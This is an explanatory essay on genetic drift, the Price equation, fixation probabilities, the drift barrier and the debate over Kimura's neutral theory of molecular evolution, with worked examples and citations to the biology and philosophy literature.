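# Genetic drift, self-organisation and the claim that evolution maximises fitness

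## The processes that change a population

Evolution is change in the heritable make-up of a population over generations. Charles Darwin explained the close match between organisms and their surroundings by natural selection. When heritable differences help some variants survive and reproduce better than others, those variants become more common. Many biologists go further and argue that, after enough selection, an organism should look as though it were built to leave as many descendants as possible. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) writes that organisms will appear "as if they are designed to maximize their survival and reproductive success", meaning their fitness.

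Gardner distinguishes two forms of adaptationism. The weak form holds that selection gives organisms an apparent purpose, though mutation and chance often spoil the result. The strong form holds that every organism is the best it could be. He calls the strong form a caricature that observation easily refutes. Biologists still use it successfully as a working method. They calculate what the best possible animal would do, compare that with what the real animal does, and revise the calculation when the two differ.

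How far evolution maximises fitness depends on what other processes besides selection change a population. If selection were the only process, every common trait would be common because it helps its bearers to reproduce, or once did. But if chance, mutation or physics can also make a trait common, its presence alone doesn't show that it has a purpose.

### Genes, variation and inheritance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some feature of the organism, and its alternative versions are called alleles. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the two may be different alleles. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Its phenotype is its actual form and behaviour, which also depends on its surroundings, so two seeds with the same genotype grow to different heights in rich and poor soil. Only part of the variation in a population therefore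 passes to the next generation. Biologists call that part heritability and measure it by comparing, for example, how far unusually tall parents and their offspring are from the average height. Heritability is 1 if the offspring deviate from the average exactly as their parents did, and 0 if the parents' height does not predict the offspring's.

New alleles come from mutations, which are changes in the DNA such as copying errors. Mutations do not arise because the organism needs them. Recombination only shuffles existing alleles when an organism forms eggs or sperm, so offspring carry combinations neither parent had.

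Natural selection changes how common different types are through heritable differences in their expected reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a list of requirements from the biologist John Endler. Individuals must vary in some trait; the trait must have a consistent relationship with survival, mating or fertility; and parents and offspring must resemble each other in it for reasons beyond a shared environment. The consistent relationship distinguishes selection from luck, which can also make types more or less common.

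Genetic drift is change in a population through chance. Chance affects which individuals reproduce. For example, a landslide may bury half a hillside, and the surviving plants may happen to include a higher proportion with white flowers. Chance also affects which alleles a parent passes on. If a parent has two different alleles of a gene and only two offspring, half the time both offspring will get the same allele and the other will not be passed on. These accidents average out in large populations and have a larger effect in small ones.

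### Expected and realised fitness

Fitness, in the technical sense, is a type's expected number of offspring. The number an individual actually leaves is its realised fitness, and the two can differ greatly. *Two Faces of Fitness*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober, describes an organism with a one-in-two chance of leaving no offspring, a one-in-four chance of leaving one, a one-in-eight chance of leaving two and a one-in-eight chance of leaving three. Its expected number is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 + 3 × 0.125 = 0.875. Its realised fitness must be a whole number, but 0.875 is roughly the average it would reach if it could live its life many times in identical circumstances.

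An old objection to Darwinism is that "survival of the fittest" is circular. If "the fittest" are simply those who leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that those who leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Philosophers usually reply that fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit organism may die in a storm without leaving offspring. On this view, the claim that fitter types tend to spread is not circular, because it links a disposition to an outcome that may not occur.

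Defining fitness as the expected number of offspring leaves some problems, because the average does not always determine which type will spread. Suppose one type leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over two years the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the fluctuating type by 1 × 3 = 3. One can correct the definition for variance, but other features of the distribution sometimes matter too, and philosophers have not agreed on a formula that covers every case. Nobody can observe an organism's expected number of offspring either, since it lives only once, so biologists usually estimate the fitness of a trait by averaging over many organisms that have it. For most questions about selection, the expected number for a type is good enough.

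Both senses of fitness differ from the everyday one, in which a fit organism is one well suited to its surroundings. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked dark and light moths into polluted and unpolluted woods, then recaptured what he could after three days to see which kind had survived better. Dark moths are harder for birds to find on soot-darkened trunks, so in the everyday sense they suit the polluted wood better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds a hypothetical case in which light moths are twice as likely to survive as caterpillars, and this exactly cancels the advantage of dark moths as adults. The dark moths would be as well hidden as before, but the two kinds would have equal fitness because fitness covers the whole life cycle. The only common scale for adding up good camouflage, healthy caterpillars and success in mating is their joint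 effect on reproduction.

### The Price equation

George R. Price came to evolutionary theory by way of chemistry, science journalism and computing, and found a compact way to keep accounts of evolutionary change. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave an equation for changes in gene frequency, which he then extended to any trait that one can put a number on:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

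Here z is the trait value of a parent, w the number of offspring it leaves, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. A bar and E both mark an average over all the parents, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from parents to offspring. The covariance Cov(w,z) is E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive if parents with high trait values tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

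The derivation takes a few lines, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, goes through it in full. A parent with w offspring counts w/w̄ times as much in the offspring generation as it did in its own, and its offspring have the average trait value z + Δz. The offspring average is therefore E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtract the parents' average z̄, and the difference between E(wz)/w̄ and z̄ is exactly Cov(w,z)/w̄. That is the whole proof. It needs a record of who descends from whom, and no assumption about genes or environments. (With sexual reproduction one counts successful eggs and sperm instead of offspring, so that each has a single parent.)

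In a hypothetical population, half the parents have trait value 0 and leave one offspring each, and half have trait value 1 and leave three each. The average trait value is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2. Offspring of the parents with value 0 also have value 0. Offspring of the parents with value 1 have value 0.8, perhaps because part of their parents' advantage came from good soil.

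- The covariance is E(wz) − w̄z̄ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Divided by w̄, it contributes +0.25.
- The average of wΔz is half of 3 × (−0.2), or −0.3. Divided by w̄, it contributes −0.15.

The average trait should therefore rise by 0.10, from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the offspring directly gives the same average, since one in every four has the value 0 and the other three have 0.8.

Biologists usually label the +0.25 "selection" and the −0.15 "transmission". The transmission term includes everything that the covariance leaves out. *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017) lists changes in the environment, mutation, and selection among parts within the parent as things it can include. The −0.15 may therefore have causes other than faulty inheritance, although biologists often attribute it to that alone.

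The change also doesn't divide cleanly between the two causes. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka ask what would have happened without each cause. In the example, if every parent had two offspring, the average trait would fall by 0.10 instead of rising by 0.10, so the differences in reproduction had an effect of 0.20. If inheritance were perfect instead, the average would rise by 0.25, so the faulty inheritance had an effect of −0.15. These effects add up to 0.05, but the actual change was 0.10. The totals differ because the two causes interact: the shortfall in inheritance affects exactly those parents who have the most offspring. Interacting causes have no separate shares that must sum to the total.

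### Chance inside the covariance

A larger problem with reading the covariance as selection is that the w in the equation is realised fitness. Suppose that the trait in the example has no effect on reproduction, and that a hailstorm happened to strike the side of the field where most of the 0 parents grew. If the counts are the same as before, one offspring against three, the covariance term is again +0.25. Queller remarks that the term technically includes drift, although most applications ignore this. Drift also enters the transmission term, since the alleles a parent passes on may not be a fair sample of the ones it carries.

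Gardner's remedy is to replace the number of offspring each parent left with the number it could expect to leave. This removes luck in who reproduces from the covariance, so the equation describes the expected change instead of the actual one. The remedy works if the size of the next generation is fixed. When that size varies, chance can alter even the average outcome, as Rice (2008) shows in *A stochastic version of the Price equation* with a population of two parents. One has trait 0 and leaves no offspring or one, with equal probability; the other has trait 1 and leaves one or two. The expected numbers are 0.5 and 1.5, the same ratio of one to three as before. In an infinite population the average trait would rise by 1/4. With two parents there are four equally likely outcomes, with rises of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1/6, and their average is 7/24, slightly more than 1/4. Each offspring has more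 influence on the average trait when there are few others, so the outcomes with few offspring raise the result.

Differential reproduction can have a clear cause and still not be selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on natural selection compares two pairs of plant genotypes. In the first pair, one genotype sprouts faster than the other, shades it, and sets more seed, which is selection. In the second pair, the genotypes would do equally well in any given soil, but their seeds scatter at random over a field with patches of lead, and one genotype happens to land on the lead more often. It leaves fewer seeds because of the soil it landed on, not because of any difference between the genotypes. If the seeds were scattered again, the gap in seed number would probably vanish or reverse. The entry classifies this as a kind of drift. To tell the two cases apart, biologists grow both genotypes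 side by side in the same soil, which is called a common-garden experiment.

It is also a mistake to assume that selection is absent whenever allele frequencies stay constant. Suppose that a gene has two alleles, A and a, and that every individual with two copies of the same allele dies before it can breed. All the survivors are Aa. Their offspring are AA, Aa and aa in the ratio 1:2:1, so half of each generation dies young. Selection is strong, yet the frequency of A stays at one half and its covariance with fitness is zero.

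The Price equation is a form of bookkeeping, and some critics think it is nothing more. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. He values the equation because it defines selection in general terms; to predict anything, one has to add a model of the particular case. On either view, the equation does not imply that anything is maximised. The trait z can be running speed or the number of harmful mutations an animal carries, and its average can fall as easily as it can rise. The equation covers a single generation and does not determine w or Δz in the next. It applies to weighted averages of any kind, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias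 law of algorithmic learning*, has used it for learning algorithms. An argument that evolution maximises fitness therefore needs further assumptions, and its success depends on them.

### The modern synthesis and self-organisation

Between about 1920 and 1950, biologists united Darwin's theory of selection with Gregor Mendel's genetics. The resulting theory, the modern synthesis (often called neo-Darwinism), ranked the processes described above. In this view, mutation and recombination supply variation, but selection gives evolution its direction and explains adaptation. Large changes are small changes in allele frequency accumulated over many generations. The synthesis also recognised drift, though Sewall Wright, a founder of the mathematical theory, gave it a larger role than his fellow founder Ronald Fisher did. Later critics have disputed the ranking much more than the list of processes.

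Self-organisation is the appearance of ordered structure from local interactions, without a plan and without selection for that structure. The standard physical example is a thin layer of oil heated from below. Under gentle heat, the oil stays still and heat passes up through it. Once the temperature difference between bottom and top exceeds a threshold, warm oil, which is lighter, rises in some places while cooler oil sinks in others, and the layer settles into a pattern of convection cells, often hexagonal and similar in size. Each bit of oil responds only to the heat and motion next to it. Natural selection does not produce the pattern, because convection cells have no offspring and no heredity.

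The matter in organisms also interacts locally, so self-organisation may shape regular patterns in their bodies. The Price equation has no separate term for self-organisation, which influences the trait values that parents and their mutant offspring can have. Selection may then keep, adjust or remove such a pattern. Showing that stripes help an animal to hide does not explain why its skin could produce stripes.

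## How genetic drift works and what selection cannot detect

Chance changes the genetic makeup of every finite population, and the size of the change depends mainly on how many individuals breed. Biologists usually calculate it with the Wright–Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed independently. The model is easy to analyse, although *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, notes that it lacks biological realism.

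### The Wright–Fisher model

The model describes a population of N individuals that all breed at once and die before their offspring breed. Each individual has two copies of a gene, making 2N copies in total. The model builds the next generation by picking a parental copy at random, duplicating it, putting the original back, and repeating this until there are 2N new copies. Every parental copy has the same chance of being picked at every draw, so there is no selection. Even so, some copies leave several descendants and others leave none.

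Suppose a fraction p of the copies are allele A. Each draw gives A with probability p, so the number of A copies in the next generation is distributed like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The new frequency is still p on average, so drift has no directional bias. Its variance is p(1−p)/(2N). In a population of 16 individuals with p = 1/2, the standard deviation is √(0.25/32), about 0.09, or roughly 3 copies out of 32. With 10,000 individuals, it is about 0.0035.

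The next generation starts from the new frequency, and nothing pulls it back to the old one. In *Sampling alleles, genetic drift and effective population size*, Januario, Viol and Rabosky (2024) simulate a population of 32 individuals, or 64 gene copies, in which allele A starts with 16 copies. Over the following five generations, the count is 14, 17, 18, 23 and 23. A second run would take a different path. The count stops changing only when it reaches 0 or 64, because only one allele is then left to draw.

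Without new mutations, one allele therefore eventually replaces all the others in every population in the model, which is called fixation. At that point the gene copies may still descend from several of the 2N copies in the starting population, but eventually they will all descend from just one. Each of the original copies has the same chance of being that ancestor, so a new neutral mutation, which starts as one copy, has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. A neutral allele at frequency p has a chance of p.

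Drift can take a long time to fix or eliminate A. Runge, Liehrmann and Spinga (2022), in *Exponential Integral Solutions for Fixation Time in Wright-Fisher Model With Selection*, give the classic result for the neutral case. With 2N gene copies and a starting frequency of p, the average time until A is either fixed or lost is −4N[p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)] generations. If A starts at a frequency of one half, this is about 2.8N generations, or 44 for a population of 16 and almost 28,000 for a population of 10,000.

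### Buri's fruit flies

In 1956 Peter Buri published an experiment that closely resembled the model. He kept many small, isolated lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and started each generation with 16 flies picked at random from the previous generation's offspring. Each line began with equal numbers of two alleles, bw and bw75. He could count the alleles from the flies' eye colour, which differs between flies with two copies of bw, two of bw75 or one of each.

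Buri tracked 212 lines in two series, and textbooks usually describe the series with 107 lines. After 19 generations, bw75 had disappeared from 30 of those 107 lines and become fixed in 28, while the other 49 still had both alleles. The similar counts of loss and fixation are expected if neither allele had much of an advantage. All the lines started alike and lived under the same conditions, yet more than half had lost one allele or the other.

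This was faster than the simple model predicts. With 16 equally successful flies in each generation, only about a fifth of the lines should have reached fixation by then. Real flies do not breed equally well, so fewer parents contribute most of the next generation. Biologists allow for this with the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. In Buri's other series, of 105 lines, variation declined roughly as the model predicts for 23 gene copies instead of 32, so Ne was about 11.5.

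Fluctuations in population size also lower Ne. Over several generations, Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the population sizes, which gives the smallest sizes the most weight. A population that has 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 for one has an average size of 901, but its Ne is only about 92. A single crash can therefore affect genetic variation long after the population recovers.

### The chance that a mutation spreads

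We can add selection to the model by giving allele A a slightly better chance at each draw. Each copy of A raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a proportion s. Motoo Kimura worked out how likely such an allele is to reach fixation.

Let u(p) be the chance of fixation when A has frequency p. After one generation the frequency is p + Δp, and the chance is u(p + Δp). The average of this over all possible values of Δp must equal u(p), since merely waiting a generation cannot change the odds. If the changes are small, this condition becomes

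E(Δp)u′(p) + ½E(Δp²)u″(p) = 0

Selection makes the average change E(Δp) approximately sp(1−p). Drift makes the average squared change E(Δp²) approximately p(1−p)/2N. The factor p(1−p) cancels, which leaves u″ + 4Nsu′ = 0. The chance must be 0 when A is absent and 1 when it is the only allele, so

u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new mutation has p = 1/2N, and its chance of fixation is therefore

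(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

if N is also the effective population size. The table compares this with the chance of a neutral mutation, for a mutation that changes fitness by one part in 10,000.

| Ne | Chance if neutral | Beneficial (s = 0.0001), relative to neutral | Harmful (s = −0.0001), relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.2 times | 0.81 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.1 times | 0.07 times |
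| 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 40 times | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 400 times | practically zero |

In the smallest population, the beneficial mutation is barely more likely than a neutral one to spread through the whole population, and the harmful mutation is not much less likely to. In the largest, the beneficial mutation is 400 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, but its chance is still only about 1 in 5,000. Nearly all mutations with such a small benefit disappear, usually while only a few copies exist. A large population improves partly because the same beneficial mutation can occur in it many times.

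The effect of selection depends on the product Ns, not on s alone. When 4Ns is small, the chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutation is approximately 1 + 2Ns, so selection makes little difference if |s| is well below 1/Ne. The transition is gradual, and selection still has a clear effect at |s| = 1/Ne (the row for 10,000) but very little at a tenth of that value (the row for 1,000). Some authors put the boundary at 1/(2Ne) or 1/(4Ne), but all are rules of thumb for the same transition.

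We can estimate Ne for human ancestry from genetic differences between people. In the model, two gene copies have a 1/(2Ne) chance of coming from the same parental copy in the previous generation, so their most recent common ancestor lived 2Ne generations ago on average. Mutations have accumulated on both lines of descent since then, which makes the expected difference between the copies 4Ne times the mutation rate. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one position in a thousand, and Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, give a human mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per position per generation. Dividing 0.001 by 4 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ gives an Ne of about 20,000.

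The threshold 1/Ne is then about 0.00005. If people had two children on average, an allele at the threshold would raise the expected number to 2.0001. For most of human ancestry, drift largely determined what happened to alleles with smaller effects than that. The estimate is rough because it assumes that most positions are neutral and that the population size was constant. It also reflects a long past when human numbers were small, rather than today's population of eight billion.

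### Nearly neutral mutations and the drift barrier

Tomoko Ohta built a theory of molecular evolution on this threshold in the 1970s. Kimura had proposed that most of the molecular changes that spread through populations are neutral, but Ohta argued that many are slightly harmful. Selection removes these nearly neutral mutations from a large population, but in a small one they can reach fixation almost as often as neutral mutations, so small populations should accumulate more of them. The theory gives no single figure for the share of molecular change due to drift, which biologists still debate.

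African killifish, some of which live in ponds that dry up every year, fit the prediction. Beichman and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues, who found that the species in the most unstable habitats were the worst at clearing potentially harmful mobile pieces of DNA from their genomes. In the turquoise killifish, nearly 40 per cent of genes showed signs of weakened selection. Small populations are probably only part of the reason, because a fish that will die when its pond dries gains nothing from genes that would keep it healthy for another year. Selection on those genes would be weak even in a large population.

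Michael Lynch used the same reasoning to explain why traits stop improving. As a trait nears its best possible state, each further improvement tends to add less to fitness. Once an improvement would add less than about 1/Ne, selection can no longer reliably establish it. He called this limit the drift barrier, and its main test case is the mutation rate.

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should generally favour more accurate copying and repair of DNA by acting against mutator alleles, which raise the mutation rate. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates a mutator from most of the harmful mutations it causes. Lynch estimated that its disadvantage is therefore only about the fitness lost to the new mutations it causes in one generation. If a mutator causes one extra harmful mutation per hundred births, and each of these mutations lowers fitness by 0.1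 per cent, its disadvantage is 0.00001. That is well below the threshold for an Ne of 20,000, but ten times the threshold for an Ne of a million. The smaller population would accumulate such mutators until its mutation rate had risen enough for selection to act against the next one.

The hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller effective population sizes (Ne). Mice have a much larger Ne than humans, and Beichman and colleagues report that mice have 3.5 to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per position per generation, less than half the human rate. They also describe a study by Bergeron and colleagues, who compared parents and offspring in 68 vertebrate species and found lower mutation rates in species with larger Ne. Related species tend to have similar population sizes, but this did not explain the correlation.

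Generation time complicates the comparison, because species with a small Ne tend to breed late. Their eggs and sperm have had more time, and usually more cell divisions, to collect mutations. This could raise the rate per generation even if selection were equally effective everywhere. Per year, mice have a higher mutation rate than humans. Errors in estimating the mutation rate can also produce the predicted correlation on their own if researchers calculate Ne by dividing genetic diversity by that rate, as in the human example above. Any overestimate of the mutation rate then lowers the estimate of Ne.

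The main rival view is that selection keeps the mutation rate near an optimum above zero. One version holds that accurate copying takes more time and energy. RNA viruses do show a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but according to Beichman and colleagues, the energy required explains little of the variation in mutation rates outside viruses. Another version holds that a population with too few mutations can't adapt when conditions change. Some bacteria do mutate more under stress, though this may be a side effect of emergency DNA repair. The idea also fits poorly with the low mutation rates in protein-coding genes, where useful mutations are most likely to occur.

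Baleen whales average 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per position per generation, which is close to the human rate and high for a mammal, even though some can live for 200 years and might be expected to need exceptionally good DNA repair. The drift barrier explains this by their small effective populations. It is the better general explanation of the two, although the vertebrate data cannot yet show how much of the pattern comes from drift and how much from generation time. If it is right, selection can favour a lower mutation rate in every species and still leave most of them with rates well above the lowest they could achieve.

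### When stronger selection favours the lucky

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which stronger selection speeds up adaptation only up to a point. Each generation has N juveniles. A juvenile inherits its parent's genotype, a single number, with a random mutation added. Its phenotype is its genotype plus random noise, which it does not pass on. The K juveniles with the highest phenotypes breed, and each leaves the same number of offspring.

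Two quantities, γ and μ, determine the result. The strength of selection depends on γ, which sets the number of breeders, K = N^γ, so a smaller γ means fewer breeders. The ratio of the typical size of mutations to that of the noise is μ. At μ = 1/3, for example, the noise is three times as large as the mutations.

For each μ below 1, the average genotype improves fastest at a critical value of γ. If the mutations and the noise both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the critical value is 1/2 at μ = 1/3. In a population of a million juveniles, that means 1,000 breeders, and breeding from only the top 100 would slow adaptation. At μ = 1/2 the critical value falls to 1/3, or 100 breeders. Above μ = 1 there is no critical value. These values are exact only for an infinite population, and finite populations approach them very slowly, so the numbers of breeders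 are rough guides.

The turning point arises because the best phenotypes and the best genotypes belong to different individuals. When very few juveniles can breed, the phenotype required is higher than even the best genotype produces without favourable noise, so every breeder has been lucky. The few juveniles with the best genotypes usually have ordinary luck, so they don't breed and their genotypes disappear. When more juveniles can breed, the cut-off is low enough for the best genotypes to be passed on. The population still adapts when very few breed, but more slowly, and the slowdown appears over many generations rather than in the immediate response to selection.

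Harsh selection also makes ancestry more random. In the "luckiest" regime, two randomly chosen individuals have a common ancestor about 1/μ generations back, regardless of population size. That is only about four generations if the noise is four times as large as the mutations.

Talyigás and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with normally distributed noise and in a version of the model with sexual reproduction. Nobody has yet tested it in living organisms. Talyigás and colleagues suggest an experiment in which microbes swim through a tube towards food and only the fastest reproduce, with the fraction that reproduces varied. The model has a strict cut-off and very large broods, so it probably applies better to breeding programmes than to animals that raise a few young.

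### Is drift a cause?

Philosophers disagree about whether drift is a cause of evolution or a statistical description of its outcomes. Elliott Sober compared evolution to Newtonian mechanics, with selection, mutation and drift as forces that together move a population. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, object that a force must have a predictable direction, which drift lacks. They also compare drift to tossing a fair coin four times. Two heads are more likely than four, but the coin and the way of tossing it explain both results, without chance as an extra cause. Likewise, if the fitter of two traits spreads in one population and the less fit trait spreads in another just like it, both outcomes may have the same causes.

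Matthen and Ariew argue that individual deaths cannot be sorted into those due to selection and those due to drift, because evolutionary theory deals in probabilities and leaves out the details of particular events. This is their reply to the suggestion that drift acts in such events, as when lightning kills the animal with better eyesight. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* develops the point by describing drift as a product of the uncertainty that remains when a theory ignores some of the relevant facts.

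The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* sets out the opposing view, that drift is a physical process of sampling. A blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn samples them without regard to colour. Similarly, drift occurs when heritable differences play no causal role in which organisms reproduce or which eggs and sperm succeed. When they do, the process is selection. Roberta Millstein adds that one must define both by the process, not the result, so selection with an unlikely outcome is still selection.

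This definition makes the distinction clear, but it doesn't quite match how biologists talk about the fixation formula. They usually say that a beneficial mutation disappears "through drift", even when its advantage affected some of the births and deaths involved. The causal view is more convincing about population size. If Buri had used 160 flies per generation instead of 16, far fewer of his lines would have lost an allele in 19 generations. Population size therefore affects how far lines diverge, although it doesn't determine which allele any one line will lose.

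In the Wright–Fisher model, drift looks exactly like coin-tossing, which makes it easy to regard as mere sampling error. Der, Epstein and Plotkin (2011), in *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift*, analyse other models that have the same mean and variance in each generation but can otherwise behave differently. Clatterbuck, in *Drift beyond Wright–Fisher*, argues that philosophers have made the statistical view seem more plausible by concentrating on a single model.

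## How much molecular change is due to drift

In the 1960s biologists began to compare the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the same protein across species. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most of the differences had spread by drift and had brought no advantage. His neutral theory of molecular evolution concerns substitutions, the molecular changes that have replaced an older version throughout a species. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* notes that Kimura held harmful mutations to be common and beneficial ones rare. Selection removes most of the harmful ones before they spread. Beneficial mutations still build adaptations such as eyes and wings, but on this view they account for very few substitutions.

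The neutral theory also covers variation within a species. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* divides the theory into separate claims: nearly all new mutations are neutral or strongly harmful, beneficial mutations contribute almost nothing to the differences between species, and selection on neighbouring genes has little effect on neutral alleles. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

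### The neutral rate and the molecular clock

If each of the 2N gene copies in a population has a chance μ of a new neutral mutation per generation, the population gains 2Nμ of them every generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, as in the Wright–Fisher model, so the rate of neutral substitution is

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

The rate of neutral substitution does not depend on population size. Suppose the neutral mutation rate, μ, is one in 100,000 per gene copy per generation. A diploid population of 1,000 gets a new neutral mutation every 50 generations on average, and one in 2,000 of these reaches fixation. A population of a million gets 20 per generation, but only one in two million reaches fixation. Both average one substitution per 100,000 generations. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) add that the result works well for mutations that are neutral in every environment and alongside every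 other gene, which is a stricter condition than being neutral under current conditions.

Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling had already noticed that the differences between two species' haemoglobins are roughly proportional to the time since the species separated. The neutral theory explains this "molecular clock" simply, because two lineages that separated t generations ago should differ by about 2μt neutral substitutions, whatever their population sizes. If beneficial mutations caused most of the change, a steady rate would be harder to explain, because the rate would depend on population size and on how often conditions changed.

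### How much DNA does selection protect?

Biologists can also use the neutral rate to find DNA that matters to the organism. If only a fraction f of the mutations in a stretch of DNA are neutral and the rest are harmful, substitutions accumulate there at the rate fμ, where μ is the mutation rate. Stretches that differ unusually little between species are therefore probably functional.

In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a project to catalogue activity in human DNA, assigned a biochemical function to 80 per cent of the genome. It counted DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or proteins bound to it in at least one of the cell types studied. Comparisons between species give much lower figures. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection currently preserves about 8 per cent of the human genome. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammals, put the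 figure at at least 10.7 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions of "function". A protein can bind to a stretch of DNA without affecting the organism, and cells make a good deal of RNA that they then break down. Estimates based on conservation can miss DNA that became useful only recently, or DNA whose length matters but whose sequence doesn't. Such cases seem unlikely to raise the figure from 10 per cent to 80.

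Another argument starts from the human mutation rate given earlier, at which a child has about 75 new mutations. If 80 per cent of the genome needed its present sequence, about 60 of these would fall in functional DNA. Under simple assumptions, parents could not then have enough children for selection to remove the harmful mutations as fast as they arose. The argument's strength depends on how many of the 60 are harmful and how far selection can remove several at once when they occur in the same individual.

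The lower figures are the relevant ones for drift because they measure whether changing the DNA affects reproduction. They imply that most differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes are neutral or nearly so. Kern and Hahn (2018), in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, reject Kimura's theory but accept that much of the DNA of animals and plants has no function. The harder dispute is about functional DNA, especially the genes for proteins.

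### The McDonald–Kreitman test

Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can stand for the same amino acid. Some mutations therefore leave the protein unchanged. Biologists call these synonymous and usually treat them as neutral. John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used them in 1991 as a baseline for mutations that do change an amino acid. Here are invented counts for a set of genes in two related species:

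| | Fixed differences between the species | Variants within one species |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous | 100 | 50 |
| Amino acid changed | 40 | 10 |

Within the species there is one amino-acid variant for every five synonymous variants. If all the variants are neutral, the fixed differences should show the same ratio, since today's variants are a sample of what may become fixed later. With 100 synonymous differences, we expect 20 amino-acid differences, but there are 40. The test attributes the extra 20 to beneficial mutations. These spread quickly, so they add to the fixed differences while rarely appearing among the variants. The estimated share of amino-acid substitutions due to positive selection (selection in favour of a new mutation) is called α, and here it is

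α = 1 − (100 × 10)/(40 × 50) = 0.5

Slightly harmful mutations bias the estimate of α downwards because they can persist for a while as variants but seldom reach fixation. Adding five such variants to the example would bring the amino-acid variants to 15, raise the expected number of fixed differences to 30, and lower α to 0.25.

Population growth can have the opposite effect. Suppose the species' population was once small and accumulated slightly harmful mutations, but has since grown enough for selection to remove new ones. The species would then have many amino-acid differences from its relative but few amino-acid variants within its own population. The counts in the table could arise this way without a single beneficial mutation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, argue that selection against harmful mutations has confounded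 many reported signals of positive selection.

The proportion of amino-acid substitutions fixed by positive selection, called α, is about 0.5 in fruit flies, according to the studies that Kern and Hahn review. Early estimates for humans were close to zero, although many human proteins that interact with pathogens show clear signs of positive selection. Later work that corrected for past population sizes raised the human estimate to at least 0.2. The fly result is hard to reconcile with a negligible role for beneficial mutations. The human result is less certain because it depends heavily on assumptions about population history.

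### The dispute over rejecting the theory

Kern and Hahn argue that the neutral theory rested on poor evidence from the start. Kimura's 1968 argument used J. B. S. Haldane's idea of the "cost of selection". For one allele to replace another by selection, individuals without the new allele must leave fewer descendants, and a population can sustain only so many of these replacements at once. Kimura calculated that mammalian proteins were changing faster than Haldane's limit allowed, and concluded that most of the changes had to be neutral. But he scaled up from three proteins as if some four billion positions in the genome coded for protein, when the true number is nearer 30 million. Kern and Hahn say that correcting this alone would have removed the conflict. Joseph Felsenstein also showed in 1971 that the limit can vary by orders of magnitude, depending on how common the beneficial allele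 is at first and how many offspring each parent has.

By then, Kimura and Tomoko Ohta had turned to the molecular clock as probably their strongest evidence. With data from more proteins, the clock proved much less regular than it first appeared.

Kern and Hahn's broadest modern evidence is that, in almost every species examined, genetic variation is lower in the parts of chromosomes where recombination is rarer. When a beneficial allele spreads, the DNA around it spreads too and displaces other versions. When selection removes a harmful allele, the neutral variants beside it disappear too. Recombination weakens both effects by separating alleles from the DNA around them. The two effects might also help explain why genetic diversity differs far less between species than population size does, a puzzle that Corbett-Detig, Hartl and Sackton (2015) investigated with genomic data in *Natural Selection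 Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species*. Kern and Hahn take the link between variation and recombination to mean that selection has recently disturbed almost every part of the genome, whereas the neutral theory expects a balance between mutation and drift. They conclude that biologists should look for a new theory.

Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, call this "probably a minority view" and reject the arguments for it. They conclude that the founding ideas of Kimura and Ohta are correct. Michael Lynch, who proposed the drift barrier, is a co-author of the paper.

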